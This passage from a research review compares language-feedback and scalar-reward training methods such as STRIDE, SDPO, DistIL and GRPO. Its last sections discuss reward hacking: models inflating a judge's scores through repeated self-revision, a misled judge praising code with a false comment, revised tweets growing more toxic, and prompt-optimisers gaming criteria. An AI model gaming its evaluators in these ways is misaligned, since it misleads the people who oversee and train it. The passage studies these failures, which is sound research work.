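Each attempt in the last step therefore still provides at most one bit. The comments help by making success more common. On problems where every ordinary attempt had failed, the restarted attempts succeeded 6.8% of the time, and at that rate a verdict carries 0.36 bits on average. Even so, all five attempts in a group would fail 70% of the time if they were independent, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

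Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the comments from the effect of the restarts. These are the scores on MATH-500:

| Restarts after a failure | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 74.6 | n/a |
| From the first wrong step | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| From that step and every earlier one | 79.1 | 84.6 |

The comments added about 4 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Even without comments, restarting from several places scored 4.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO, though it still relied on the verifier to locate the fault. Extra computing time doesn't explain the result, because GRPO reached at most 75.2 when given the same 40 hours.

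### When language makes learning exponentially faster

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*) gives a theory of how much richer feedback can speed up learning. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as a complete solution to a problem, and reads a comment on it. Each action has a reward that the agent never sees.

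The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action. After each comment, it rules out the hypotheses that don't fit. The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set, and that the agent can work out the rewards each hypothesis implies and check whether it is consistent with a comment. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other.

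The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult it is to learn from a given kind of feedback. An action's reward is still uncertain if two hypotheses both fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that action. The dimension is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward was still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. It is infinite when the feedback is random text, which rules out no hypotheses, and can be 1 when the feedback reveals the best action.

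Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of L steps, with |S| possibilities for each step. The reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column sets |S| to 10 and L to 5 and ignores constant factors:

| Feedback | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 50 |
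| What that step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

An agent that gets only the verdict may have to try every combination of options. If it knows where the first error is, it can try up to ten options for the first step, keep the one that works, and move on to the second. If it gets a correction, it doesn't have to try the options. The dimension grows exponentially with the number of steps when the feedback is only a verdict, but for the other kinds of feedback it grows in proportion to the number of steps or stays constant.

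The exponential improvement comes in the second row of the table, where the feedback is a number. A judge who scored each solution by how many steps were right before the first error would give the agent the same information. So the theorem shows that detailed feedback can be exponentially better than a bare verdict, but not that language is better than numbers. Language has a clearer advantage in the third row, because a sentence can name the missing step without anyone first agreeing on a code for every possible step.

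Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, and prove a limit on its regret, which is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action every time. After T rounds, the regret is at most about

$$T^{\alpha}\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and α is no more than 3/4. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX that had a language model write and check several hypotheses did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

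The theory covers an agent that reads feedback in its prompt, so it doesn't show how much of that feedback a weight update retains. It also compares worst cases, whereas a trained model rarely starts from nothing. The model that gets each step right 40% of the time needs about 100 attempts to solve the five-step problem, rather than 100,000. Tayal and colleagues still list the lack of formal guarantees as an open problem, and suggest modelling the critic as a source with a limited error rate. A critic that consistently misses the same kind of error would violate Xu and colleagues' assumption of unbiased feedback.

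### The same feedback in different forms

The fairest comparison of verbal and numerical feedback keeps the source of the feedback the same and changes only its form. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, though with control policies, mostly for simulated robots, rather than language models. The policies learned from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality.

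A program with fixed rules labelled every action in three ways: how far the task had progressed, whether the action was a good one, and how the robot should move. A small language model, the captioner, learned to predict these labels from the robot's situation and action. The policy then trained to imitate the expert, with an extra penalty whenever its action made the expert's label less likely than the expert's own action did:

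$$\max\big(0,\ \log\mu(l \mid s, a_E) - \log\mu(l \mid s, \hat a)\big)$$

Here μ is the captioner's probability, l is the expert's label, s is the situation, a_E is the expert's action and â is the policy's. For comparison, Yang and colleagues turned the labels into a single reward, or into a set of categories with no sentences. Averaging their success rates over all eight tasks gives:

| Extra signal | Simple network | Diffusion policy |
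|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| A single reward | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Sentences | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Sentences did best with both kinds of policy, but some of their advantage may come from a better predictor. The captioner was a pretrained language model, whereas small networks trained from scratch predicted the rewards and the categories. Between those two, the categories carried more information but did only about one point better.

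A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses the same captioner throughout and changes only the sentences. The task was to put a lid on a box, using the simple network:

| Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Correct and concise | 80.4% |
| Correct but wordy | 68.0% |
| Correct labels attached to the wrong actions | 55.6% |
| Written by OpenAI's o4-mini | 55.2% |

Misplaced labels worked about as well as no labels, even though they contained the same sentences as correctly placed ones. The labels from o4-mini did no better. They agreed with the rule-based program on 52% of the descriptions of progress but only 19% of the movement instructions, and removing the movement instructions from the labels lowered the success rate from 80.4% to 65.6%. Success rates varied a lot between runs, and with the diffusion policy the wordy labels did no better than the misplaced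 ones, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that incorrect labels did not help.

Several experiments on language models also compare words with numbers, and they differ in what else changes between the two sides:

| Comparison | The same on both sides | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent with explanations or with verdicts only | Evaluator and editing system | Very little |
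| SDPO with separate or averaged token values | Feedback and self-teacher | Very little |
| FCP and GRPO | The judge | The training method, and the comments were vague |
| STRIDE and TANGO | Computing time and the verifier's accuracy | STRIDE also restarts failed attempts |
| RLTF and GRPO | The model in training | A much larger model writes RLTF's critiques |
| MulFeRL and GRPO | The program that checks answers | GPT-4o's comments and extra attempts |

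TANGO turns its verifier's comments into a score for each step, which makes it a natural comparison for STRIDE. Zhang and colleagues report averages on five mathematics benchmarks of 51.1 for STRIDE and 46.1 for TANGO with a Qwen model, and 36.0 for STRIDE and 33.5 for TANGO with a Llama model. The Qwen figures for TANGO come from the TANGO paper, and the Llama gap is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

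The first two rows are the cleanest comparisons. Feedback Descent lost most of its advantage without the explanations, while SDPO lost only part of its lead over GRPO when the feedback was reduced to one number per answer.

### Feedback that the model doesn't absorb

Models sometimes fail to use a critique even when it is right. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents this and rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model samples its answers brought only modest improvements. The cause remains unknown, and the researchers suggest training models to be more receptive. Large models did better in the newer results on user feedback, where they fixed 89% of naturalistic problems, but the tasks were different.

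A model can also use feedback well but fail to learn from it. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model made five attempts at each question. If at least one succeeded, they put a successful attempt in the self-teacher's prompt and trained the model as in SDPO. The feedback was a complete solution, which should be more informative than any critique.

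The self-teacher was often better than the student, but the student never reliably caught up. For much of training, the student answered almost no questions correctly. It had started to reuse the same patterns of reasoning and searching whatever the question, a failure that Yang, Meng and Wen call decoding collapse. The method also relies on successful attempts, so each drop in accuracy left fewer examples to learn from.

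As in SDPO, a teacher that changed freely made training unstable. With a slow-moving average of the student's past weights as the teacher instead, the average proportion of exact matches on seven sets of questions rose from 0.114 before training to 0.206 after it. GRPO reached 0.348 from the same starting model, and adding self-distillation to GRPO made it worse. A larger, separate teacher gave steadier progress, but it taught less well when its prompt also included a successful attempt.

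Yang, Meng and Wen's explanation is that a teacher given a successful attempt acts as if it had already found the evidence, while the student still has to search for it. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. The successful attempt contains the director's name, so the teacher searches for that person's birthplace immediately. The student can do the same only by guessing the name.

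The information lost in this way can be calculated. If F is the feedback, x is the question and Y is what the teacher writes next, then with the teacher first in the KL divergence, the student's lowest possible average loss is

$$\min_{\text{student}}\ \mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}(\cdot \mid x, F)\,\|\,\text{student}(\cdot \mid x))\big] = I(Y; F \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the teacher's words reveal about the feedback beyond what the question already reveals. If four directors seem equally likely to the student and the teacher always writes the one in its prompt, the loss can't fall below 2 bits. The student does best by giving each name a probability of 0.25. The search agents used the other order of the KL divergence, for which this formula isn't exact, but the student lacks the same information either way.

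This may explain why self-distillation is better suited to programming. If an error message shows that a loop stops too early, the model could have spotted the mistake without the message, using the original question and its own code. For the film question, "find out who the director is first" would be a similar lesson, because the student can follow it without knowing the director's name.

### Wrong critiques and corrections that spread too far

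Tayal and colleagues warn about mistaken critiques, citing Sharma and colleagues (2024) for evidence that honest but incorrect feedback can lead a model to go along with its user's mistake. Accurate feedback can also mislead, as when a test program correctly reports where a program crashed but the model attributes the crash to the wrong part of the code.

In STRIDE, an independent check of the final answer limits the damage from wrong comments, because a comment that leads only to wrong answers produces no update. The verifier located the error correctly only 8% of the time when training began and 68% by the end, as judged by GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tested the protection by leaving the verifier untrained, and the generator still scored 75.2 on MATH-500, slightly above ordinary GRPO's 74.6. They say their design guarantees harmless improvement, which goes further than their evidence, since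 a wrong comment can still precede a lucky correct answer. Still, bad critiques seem to have been useless rather than harmful. SDPO has no such protection against wrong comments.

A correct comment can do harm if the model applies it too widely. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues studied requests such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss. Putting the request in the prompt led models to follow it even where it was irrelevant. Their method, C3PO, generates prompts where the request applies and prompts where it doesn't. It trains the model to follow the request when it applies and to stay close to its original behaviour when it doesn't.

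A comment alone rarely shows how widely it applies. "Don't include n" might be a rule for one function, one user's preference or a general convention. A low score is also ambiguous, since it might reflect only one reader's taste. But GRPO usually spreads its updates over many tasks, so other judgements tend to outweigh an unusual one, whereas a method that learns a lot from each comment can also learn a lot from an unrepresentative one.

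### When words should beat a score

Language feedback can help most when the model almost always fails, because a pass-or-fail verdict then carries almost no information. STRIDE's success on problems with no correct attempts fits this, as do the large gains that Song and colleagues found on puzzles their model could rarely solve. The search agents, by contrast, started at about 11% accuracy, where a verdict already carries half a bit, and GRPO used it effectively.

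The feedback also has to contain something the model would not have worked out on its own. Developers can test this before training, with little compute, by comparing the model's answers with and without the comment in the prompt. Training can still work when the comment doesn't improve the answers, since SDPO solved some problems for which its self-teacher never produced a correct answer after one round of feedback. The search agents' self-teacher shows that an improvement doesn't guarantee success either, so a developer also needs to check whether someone who saw only the original question could have acted on the advice.

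Vague comments, such as the user-style remarks in Luo and colleagues' experiment, have less of an advantage over scalar reward. If a comment is useful only because it shows where the first mistake occurred, a score for each step can convey the same information.

A plain score is hard to improve on when the model succeeds about half the time and a program can check the answers exactly. Each verdict then provides close to one bit of information and is almost always right, and nobody has to work out how broadly it applies.

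## What is lost without a number

With a scalar reward, a small enough update along the exact gradient of expected reward is guaranteed to raise expected reward. Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, so a single update can still fail, but on average it pushes the model towards a higher score. Self-distillation instead pushes the model towards a teacher that has read the feedback, on the assumption that this teacher is worth imitating. Scores are also useful outside the update, such as for checking whether a new version of a model is better than the old one.

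### When a better teacher makes the student worse

It seems obvious that a student will improve by moving towards a teacher that earns more reward. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that it can get worse. Their result covers the reverse KL divergence, which SDPO uses to move a model towards its own feedback-informed probabilities. They analyse a natural-gradient step, an idealised update that allows for how strongly each weight affects the model's probabilities. For a small step of size η, expected reward changes by approximately

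$$\Delta J \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \text{student}}\left(r(y),\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when responses that are more likely under the student than under the teacher tend to receive above-average rewards. A small step therefore helps only if those responses tend to receive below-average rewards. A teacher can be much better than the student overall without meeting this condition.

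An invented example with three possible responses shows how. The last column gives the change in the student's probability, divided by η:

| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Log of student/teacher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −3.40 | +0.145 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 | −0.580 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −1.58 | +0.435 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.605, higher than the student's 0.47. But the covariance is about +0.145, so a small step of size η lowers the student's expected reward by about 0.145η.

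This happens because the update changes each probability in proportion to its current size. The student gives less probability than the teacher does to both the best response and the worst, especially the best. But it starts out four times as likely to write the worst response as the best, so the worst gains three times as much probability. All of that probability comes from the middling response, which has a reward of 0.5. The proof by Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad uses less extreme probabilities, with expected rewards of 0.325 for the teacher and 0.275 for the student, and the step again lowers the student's expected reward.

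The proof concerns one small step. If the teacher in the example stayed fixed and the student kept moving towards it, the student's expected reward would fall to about 0.40, then recover and eventually reach 0.605. In SDPO, however, the teacher usually changes during training and the feedback differs for each answer, so nothing guarantees the recovery. The proof also shows only that the failure is possible. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO's update on Qwen3-8B pointed slightly away from the direction that raised the reward on unseen problems, which is the closest evidence that the failure happens in practice.

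### Mistakes whose effects appear later

SDPO compares the student with the teacher at each token but ignores how one token affects the text that follows. Suppose the first line of a function puts the items into a set, which loses their order, and the teacher disagrees with the student only at the last line, where the function returns them. SDPO's update would correct the last line and leave the first unchanged. GRPO assigns credit less precisely, but it applies the reward for the finished function to every token, including those in the first line.

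Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad construct a case in which it matters whether an update accounts for later disagreement between student and teacher. The student picks a, b or c, then picks again, and earns a reward of 1 if its first pick is b. The student and the teacher both start by giving each letter a probability of 1/3 on the first pick, so comparing them there gives no reason to change anything, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. But after a first pick of a, the teacher makes its second pick with probabilities that the student cannot fully imitate. An update that accounts for this later disagreement lowers the probability of starting with a from 1/3 to 1/5. The probabilities of b and c each rise to 2/5, so the expected reward also rises to 2/5.

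The construction proves that token-by-token updates can be worse, but the fuller update's improvement depends on which letter earns the reward. If a earned the reward, the fuller update would lower the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Later disagreement with the teacher is a useful warning only if it signals a bad outcome, whereas a reward measures the outcome itself.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities directly

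Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad propose a method called DistIL that addresses both problems. It builds on DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert says what to do in the situations the learner has got itself into. The student writes its own rollouts, and the loss at each position is the forward cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a)$$

where a is a possible next token. This equals the forward KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The software can estimate it from sampled tokens without knowing the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a person who continues the student's unfinished text. DistIL also makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to a large loss later in the response.

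A small natural-gradient step on this loss moves every probability straight towards the teacher's:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_{\text{student}} + \eta\,(\pi_{\text{teacher}} - \pi_{\text{student}})$$

Expected reward therefore rises by η times the teacher's lead, or 0.135η in the three-response example. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad state their negative result for a broad family of divergences that includes the forward KL, but the forward KL satisfies their condition whenever the teacher is better. The failure in the example comes from the reverse KL, not from self-distillation itself.

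The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The teacher earns more reward on average than the student.
- Some change in the weights can move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in every situation at once.
- The texts on which the method compares the two models stay fixed during the step.
- The update is a small natural-gradient step.

The last assumption matters because, with an ordinary gradient step on the raw scores of the three responses, forward cross-entropy also lowers the student's expected reward, by about 0.03η. An ordinary gradient step on the reward itself would still raise expected reward. DistIL's experiments use a PPO-style update, which the proof doesn't cover.

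The third assumption ignores the later consequences that DistIL tries to account for. A separate theorem allows the student's texts to change and limits how far the student can remain below a fixed teacher. In general, this limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The theorem also requires that the student never come close to ruling out something the teacher would write.

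In practice, DistIL did better than SDPO, mostly by small margins. These are the best average scores on questions from four sciences within five hours of training, with the better of two versions of GRPO:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 28.4% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% |

DistIL's lead over SDPO comes mainly from physics. On the other three sciences, the lead averages 1.3 points for Qwen3 and 1.0 for Olmo3. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, so DistIL leads SDPO by about two programming problems.

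The clearest case for a teacher over a reward came from 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO learned nothing from them because every reward was 0. DistIL's teacher could read the reference solutions, and the student's average on five other sets of problems rose from 55.8% to 58.5%. The average rose from 66.4% to 68.0% with Qwen3-8B. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which also gives the teacher a reference solution and uses the forward KL but doesn't account for later consequences, reached 57.1% with the 4B model and 67.4% with the 8B model.

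Other experiments favour the reverse KL. In *Learning from the Self-future*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model reached 81.0% with the reverse KL and 77.9% with the forward KL. The best choice may therefore depend on the kind of model, and a proof about a small ideal step isn't enough to determine it.

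### How self-distillation narrows a model

An update can also raise the average reward while making the model less varied. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on self-distillation in mathematics up to August 2026. It identifies the dominant failure as collapse, in which the range of reasoning paths a model can produce progressively narrows. A collapsing model usually succeeds more often on a single attempt but solves fewer problems when it has many attempts at each. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

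Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trace the narrowing to the correct solutions that SDPO puts in the teacher's prompt. Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly, by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 20%. A right-or-wrong reward is the same for both methods, so the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. In SDPO, the teacher sees one of the model's own correct solutions, chosen at random, and then favours similar ones. The probabilities might be:

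| Solution in the teacher's prompt | How often | Teacher's probability of algebra | Teacher's probability of geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Geometry | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On average, the teacher still gives algebra a probability of 0.80. But the best policy under the reverse KL averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, which raises algebra to 0.84. Algebra then appears more often in the teacher's input, and the probability of algebra rises again. The forward KL averages the probabilities themselves, so in this example it would leave algebra at 0.80.

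Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the consequences by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through 16,000 graphs. Each graph had several routes to a target, some short and some long, and each route followed a chain of related concepts, such as birds or fruits. The self-distilled model was accurate on its first attempt but kept using the same easy routes, so further attempts helped little. It failed completely on new graphs in which a missing link blocked the routes to one of the two targets.

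Robert and Qader report that self-distilled Qwen3-8B solved 73.4% of science questions with one attempt, compared with a baseline of 71.9%, but only 78.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 83.6%. The baseline is probably the model trained with GRPO, since the untrained model scored about 48% on similar questions in the DistIL experiments. The self-distilled model solved a narrower range of problems than the GRPO model even though its choice of individual tokens was less predictable, so varied wording doesn't rule out collapse.

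### Collapse under scalar rewards

Reward-based training also makes models' answers less varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates GRPO with three correct answers that start out equally likely. By chance, one appears more often in the first samples. GRPO gives every correct answer the same advantage, so the most frequent answer is reinforced the most in total and appears even more often next time. Eventually the model gives only that answer. Its accuracy stays high throughout, and the reward does nothing to restore the balance.

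A KL penalty can restore the diversity of answers that a model loses in reward-based training. In a simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues with two equally good kinds of answer, GRPO kept both when the objective included a KL penalty, but self-distillation settled on one however strong the penalty was. The loss of diversity in reward-based training therefore comes from chance and from the way training proceeds, while with self-distillation even the best policy can give a narrower range of answers than the model it started from.

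Without the KL penalty, GRPO may narrow a model more. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Its answers became less varied in all three GRPO runs without the penalty, and the average number of different answers in 32 attempts at a problem fell by 1.3. In the single run of self-distillation, that number fell by 0.34. But accuracy in that run rose by only 0.6 points, so the model may have kept its variety because it learned very little.

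Some of GRPO's loss of variety was a loss of wrong answers. To exclude that part, Rath and colleagues measured how often correct solutions repeated the same three-word sequences. GRPO's were 15% less varied than those of a model trained only on its own shortest correct answers. Yet the two models solved about the same share of problems within 8 or 32 attempts. Pass@k depends only on how often the model is right. If a model solves a problem half the time, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 94%, whether it uses one method or ten. A steady pass@k therefore doesn't show that a model has kept its variety, though a fall is good evidence that it can solve fewer problems.

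### Preventing collapse

Robert and Qader argue that collapse depends heavily on what the teacher sees. A teacher that is given the answer doesn't need to check its reasoning, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to skip the checks that those words introduce. In one study they cite, self-distillation with reference solutions reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. In another, the teacher received a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This scored 5.27 points higher than giving the teacher the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A detailed critique may therefore be safer than a full answer, although no study has compared every kind of feedback under the same conditions.

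The student's existing flaws can also cause collapse, even when the teacher is a separate model with no extra information. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* used Qwen3-4B to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses ran to the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote such text, but when it scored the student's responses before training, it gave the highest advantages to long, repetitive ones, perhaps because a passage that has already repeated several times is easy to predict. Training then made these responses more common.

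Leaving out every response that reached the length limit raised the student's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting with a student that had already learned from good examples raised it to 16.4%. The first remedy is a crude score that gives a response a weight of 0 if it reached the limit and 1 otherwise.

Limiting individual updates can also help. When Luo, Chen and colleagues removed the cap on each token's contribution to the loss, their diffusion model began to collapse after about 150 steps and finished at 69.4% on GSM8K, below its score of 76.0% before training. Even with the cap, performance sometimes collapsed after its peak.

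A reward can also encourage variety directly. In the graph experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave some GRPO rollouts extra reward for using different concepts from the rest of their group, and the model explored many more routes. This works because the extra reward depends on the whole group rather than a single response.

### Comparing versions and deciding when to stop

Developers need numbers even if the training update doesn't use any. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model and 500 critiques of each. To decide which version to release, the developer has to tally how many faults each set of critiques describes, or how bad they are, and that tally is a score.

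With scores, a developer can also calculate how much evidence is needed to choose between two versions of a model. If one version solves 60% of problems and the other 63%, the developer has to test each on about 2,100 problems before the gap is twice its standard error. Many published comparisons use far fewer. Robert and Qader note that two runs of the same model can differ by 15 points on a test as small as AIME.

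The comparison should also include the starting model. On 100 hard problems from MATH500, Rath and colleagues found that GRPO did better than training on the model's own correct answers. But neither method did better than the starting model, and training on correct answers lowered its single-attempt score by about 3 points. Without the starting model's score, GRPO's advantage over the other method would have looked like an improvement over the starting model.

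Without a scalar reward, it is harder to decide when to stop training. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, the loss settled as smoothly in the run that collapsed as in a successful one, because the student was learning to match the teacher in both. A self-distillation loss measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, so it can't show whether the student should be matching it. FCP's responses kept getting shorter during training, and nothing in the training showed when they had become too short.

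Researchers usually decide when to stop training by looking at test scores. Luo, Chen and colleagues tested their model every 25 steps and reported the best result. This avoids the later collapse, but it inflates the reported score if the same test is used both to select the version and to measure it. According to Robert and Qader, OPSD's published score of 43.9% on AIME 2025 was the best during training, and the score at the end was 41.1%. They also describe a method that leaves reward out of the loss but uses it to keep self-distillation stable, by updating the teacher only when the student's reward has improved.

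These uses need far fewer scores than reward-based training. Ye and Benton's check for over-optimisation used 100 graded responses after every 50 steps. A developer can train on critiques and still pay experts to grade a small sample. The developer also needs to read the sample. In the run that ended in endless repetition, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so a developer who saw only the accuracy would have thought training was going well.

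### When critiques conflict

Two reviewers read an answer that explains how to remove duplicates from a list. One writes, "Too long. Cut the last paragraph." The other writes, "Keep the last paragraph. It warns that the function fails on lists of lists." Both reviewers are right, but neither keeping nor cutting the paragraph would satisfy them both.

Suppose 100 people will read the answer, the paragraph takes each of them 30 seconds, and 10 of them would run into the error without the warning. Keeping the paragraph adds 50 minutes of reading and prevents 10 errors, or one error for every 5 minutes. Anyone who decides whether to keep it is therefore judging, at least implicitly, whether an error is as bad as 5 minutes of reading.

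A general rule makes the same trade-off without stating it:

| Rule | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Keep a warning if at least 5% of readers need it | An error is as bad as 10 minutes of reading |
| Warnings always come first | No amount of reading is as bad as one error |
| Follow the most recent critique | The trade-off depends on who wrote last |
| Let a language model decide | The trade-off depends on the model's training and prompt |

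A developer who declines to assign numbers still ends up with a trade-off, and it may vary from case to case. How it is set depends on the training method. With FCP, the model can learn both kinds of answer, and whoever writes the request chooses between them. With SDPO, both critiques could go in the teacher's prompt, and the student would then learn whatever compromise the teacher produced.

The critiques do have an advantage over scores here. Someone who reads them might move the warning to a short comment in the code, which would satisfy both reviewers, whereas two low scores would not suggest this fix.

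### What an average hides

The usual way to combine judges is to average their scores, but an average hides disagreement. Suppose the first reviewer gives the short version of the answer 8 out of 10 and the second gives it 2. The average is 5, the same as for an answer that both reviewers gave a 5. If the two answers were in the same group, GRPO would treat them identically, although one is excellent for some readers and useless for others.

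The average also depends on how each judge uses the scale:

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 8 | 4 |
| Second reviewer | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 |

The long version wins. If the first reviewer had expressed the same preference more strongly, giving the short version 10 and the long version 0, the short version would have won with an average of 6 against 4.5. Averaging is therefore another rule that sets a trade-off, and it gives more influence to reviewers whose scores are more extreme.

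Replacing scores with majority votes between pairs of versions avoids that problem, but the votes can form a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks three versions X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences violate transitivity, one of the conditions for representing preferences as a reward. A system such as Feedback Descent, which compares each new text with the best one so far, could keep cycling through these versions without making progress.

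A developer can record the spread of the scores as well as their average. In the example, the spread distinguishes the answer that divides the reviewers from the one that both found mediocre. The developer can then read the critiques of the divisive answers and decide whether one reviewer made a mistake or the two want different things. If they want different things, it may be better to train the model to ask which kind of answer a user wants than to train it towards the average.

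## Gaming the feedback and inspecting what was learned

Supporters of verbal feedback make two safety claims for it. The first is that written feedback is harder to game than a score, so it reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. The second is that if a model stores its lessons as text, people can read what it has learned. There is good evidence for the second claim, with some important limits, but very little for the first.

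### FCP's lower scores

In Luo and colleagues' mathematics experiment, FCP and GRPO both reached their peak accuracy within 30 online steps. The scores GPT-5-nano gave both models' responses rose sharply at first, but FCP's later fell behind GRPO's. Because FCP was just as accurate despite its lower scores, Luo and colleagues conclude that it avoids the reward hacking often seen with scalar rewards and that verbal feedback is a more robust training signal.

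This is weak support for their conclusion, because GRPO's accuracy was within half a point of FCP's. If GRPO had gamed the judge at the expense of its mathematics, its accuracy should have been much lower. Its higher judge scores may have come from tricks that raised the scores without affecting the answers, or from real improvements in clarity that a test of final answers can't detect. GRPO also trains directly on those scores and FCP doesn't, so GRPO would probably have scored higher even if neither model had gamed anything.

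The judge was also hard to mislead about correctness, because its prompt included the reference answer. The paper's clearest case of over-optimisation involved FCP itself, whose responses kept getting shorter when the prompt asked for concise work. A better test would use a judge with a known weakness and count how often it gave positive feedback on bad responses from each model.

### Why a misled judge writes misleading comments

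GPT-5-nano wrote its comment and its score in the same output, after reading the same response. A response that misleads a judge will usually distort both. Suppose a function loses the order of a list but includes a comment claiming to keep it, and the judge believes the claim. It writes "Correct, and keeps the original order" and gives the function 9 out of 10. The mistake then affects each training method differently:

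| Method | Likely effect of the judge's mistake |
|---|---|
| GRPO | The high score makes the whole function more likely, including the false claim |
| FCP | The model learns to write functions like this one when its prompt contains praise |
| Self-distillation | The praise leads the self-teacher to favour the function instead of correcting it |
| Text optimisation | A model may save the advice "state in a comment that the order is kept" |

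Asking a judge for written feedback helps only if writing it makes the judge notice a false claim. This is less likely when the judge is the same model that wrote the claim. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the judge shares the writer's blind spots.

### Gaming a judge through revision alone

A model can game a judge without any change to its weights, as Pan, He and colleagues showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They had a model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. Before each revision, a judge criticised the essay, suggested improvements and gave it scores from 1 to 10. The writer and the judge were the same model with different instructions. Human graders, who all had a humanities degree or taught humanities, later scored the essays using the same criteria.

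With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where the human scores kept rising along with the judge's. A second copy of the judge was given one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange between author and judge, not simply from using a model to grade essays. The gap was severe when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both to misread the criteria in the same way.

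GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later essays rose. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. Detailed written feedback didn't prevent the gaming, but the author model read the scores as well as the comments, so the experiment can't show what comments alone would have done. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which a model revised tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic.

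More recently, *PREFPO* found similar behaviour in systems that revise prompts. It calls gaming the evaluation criteria "prompt hacking" and reports a rate of 86% for TextGrad, which works from written criticism, and 37% for its own method, which learns from pairwise comparisons.

### Training against rubrics and model judges

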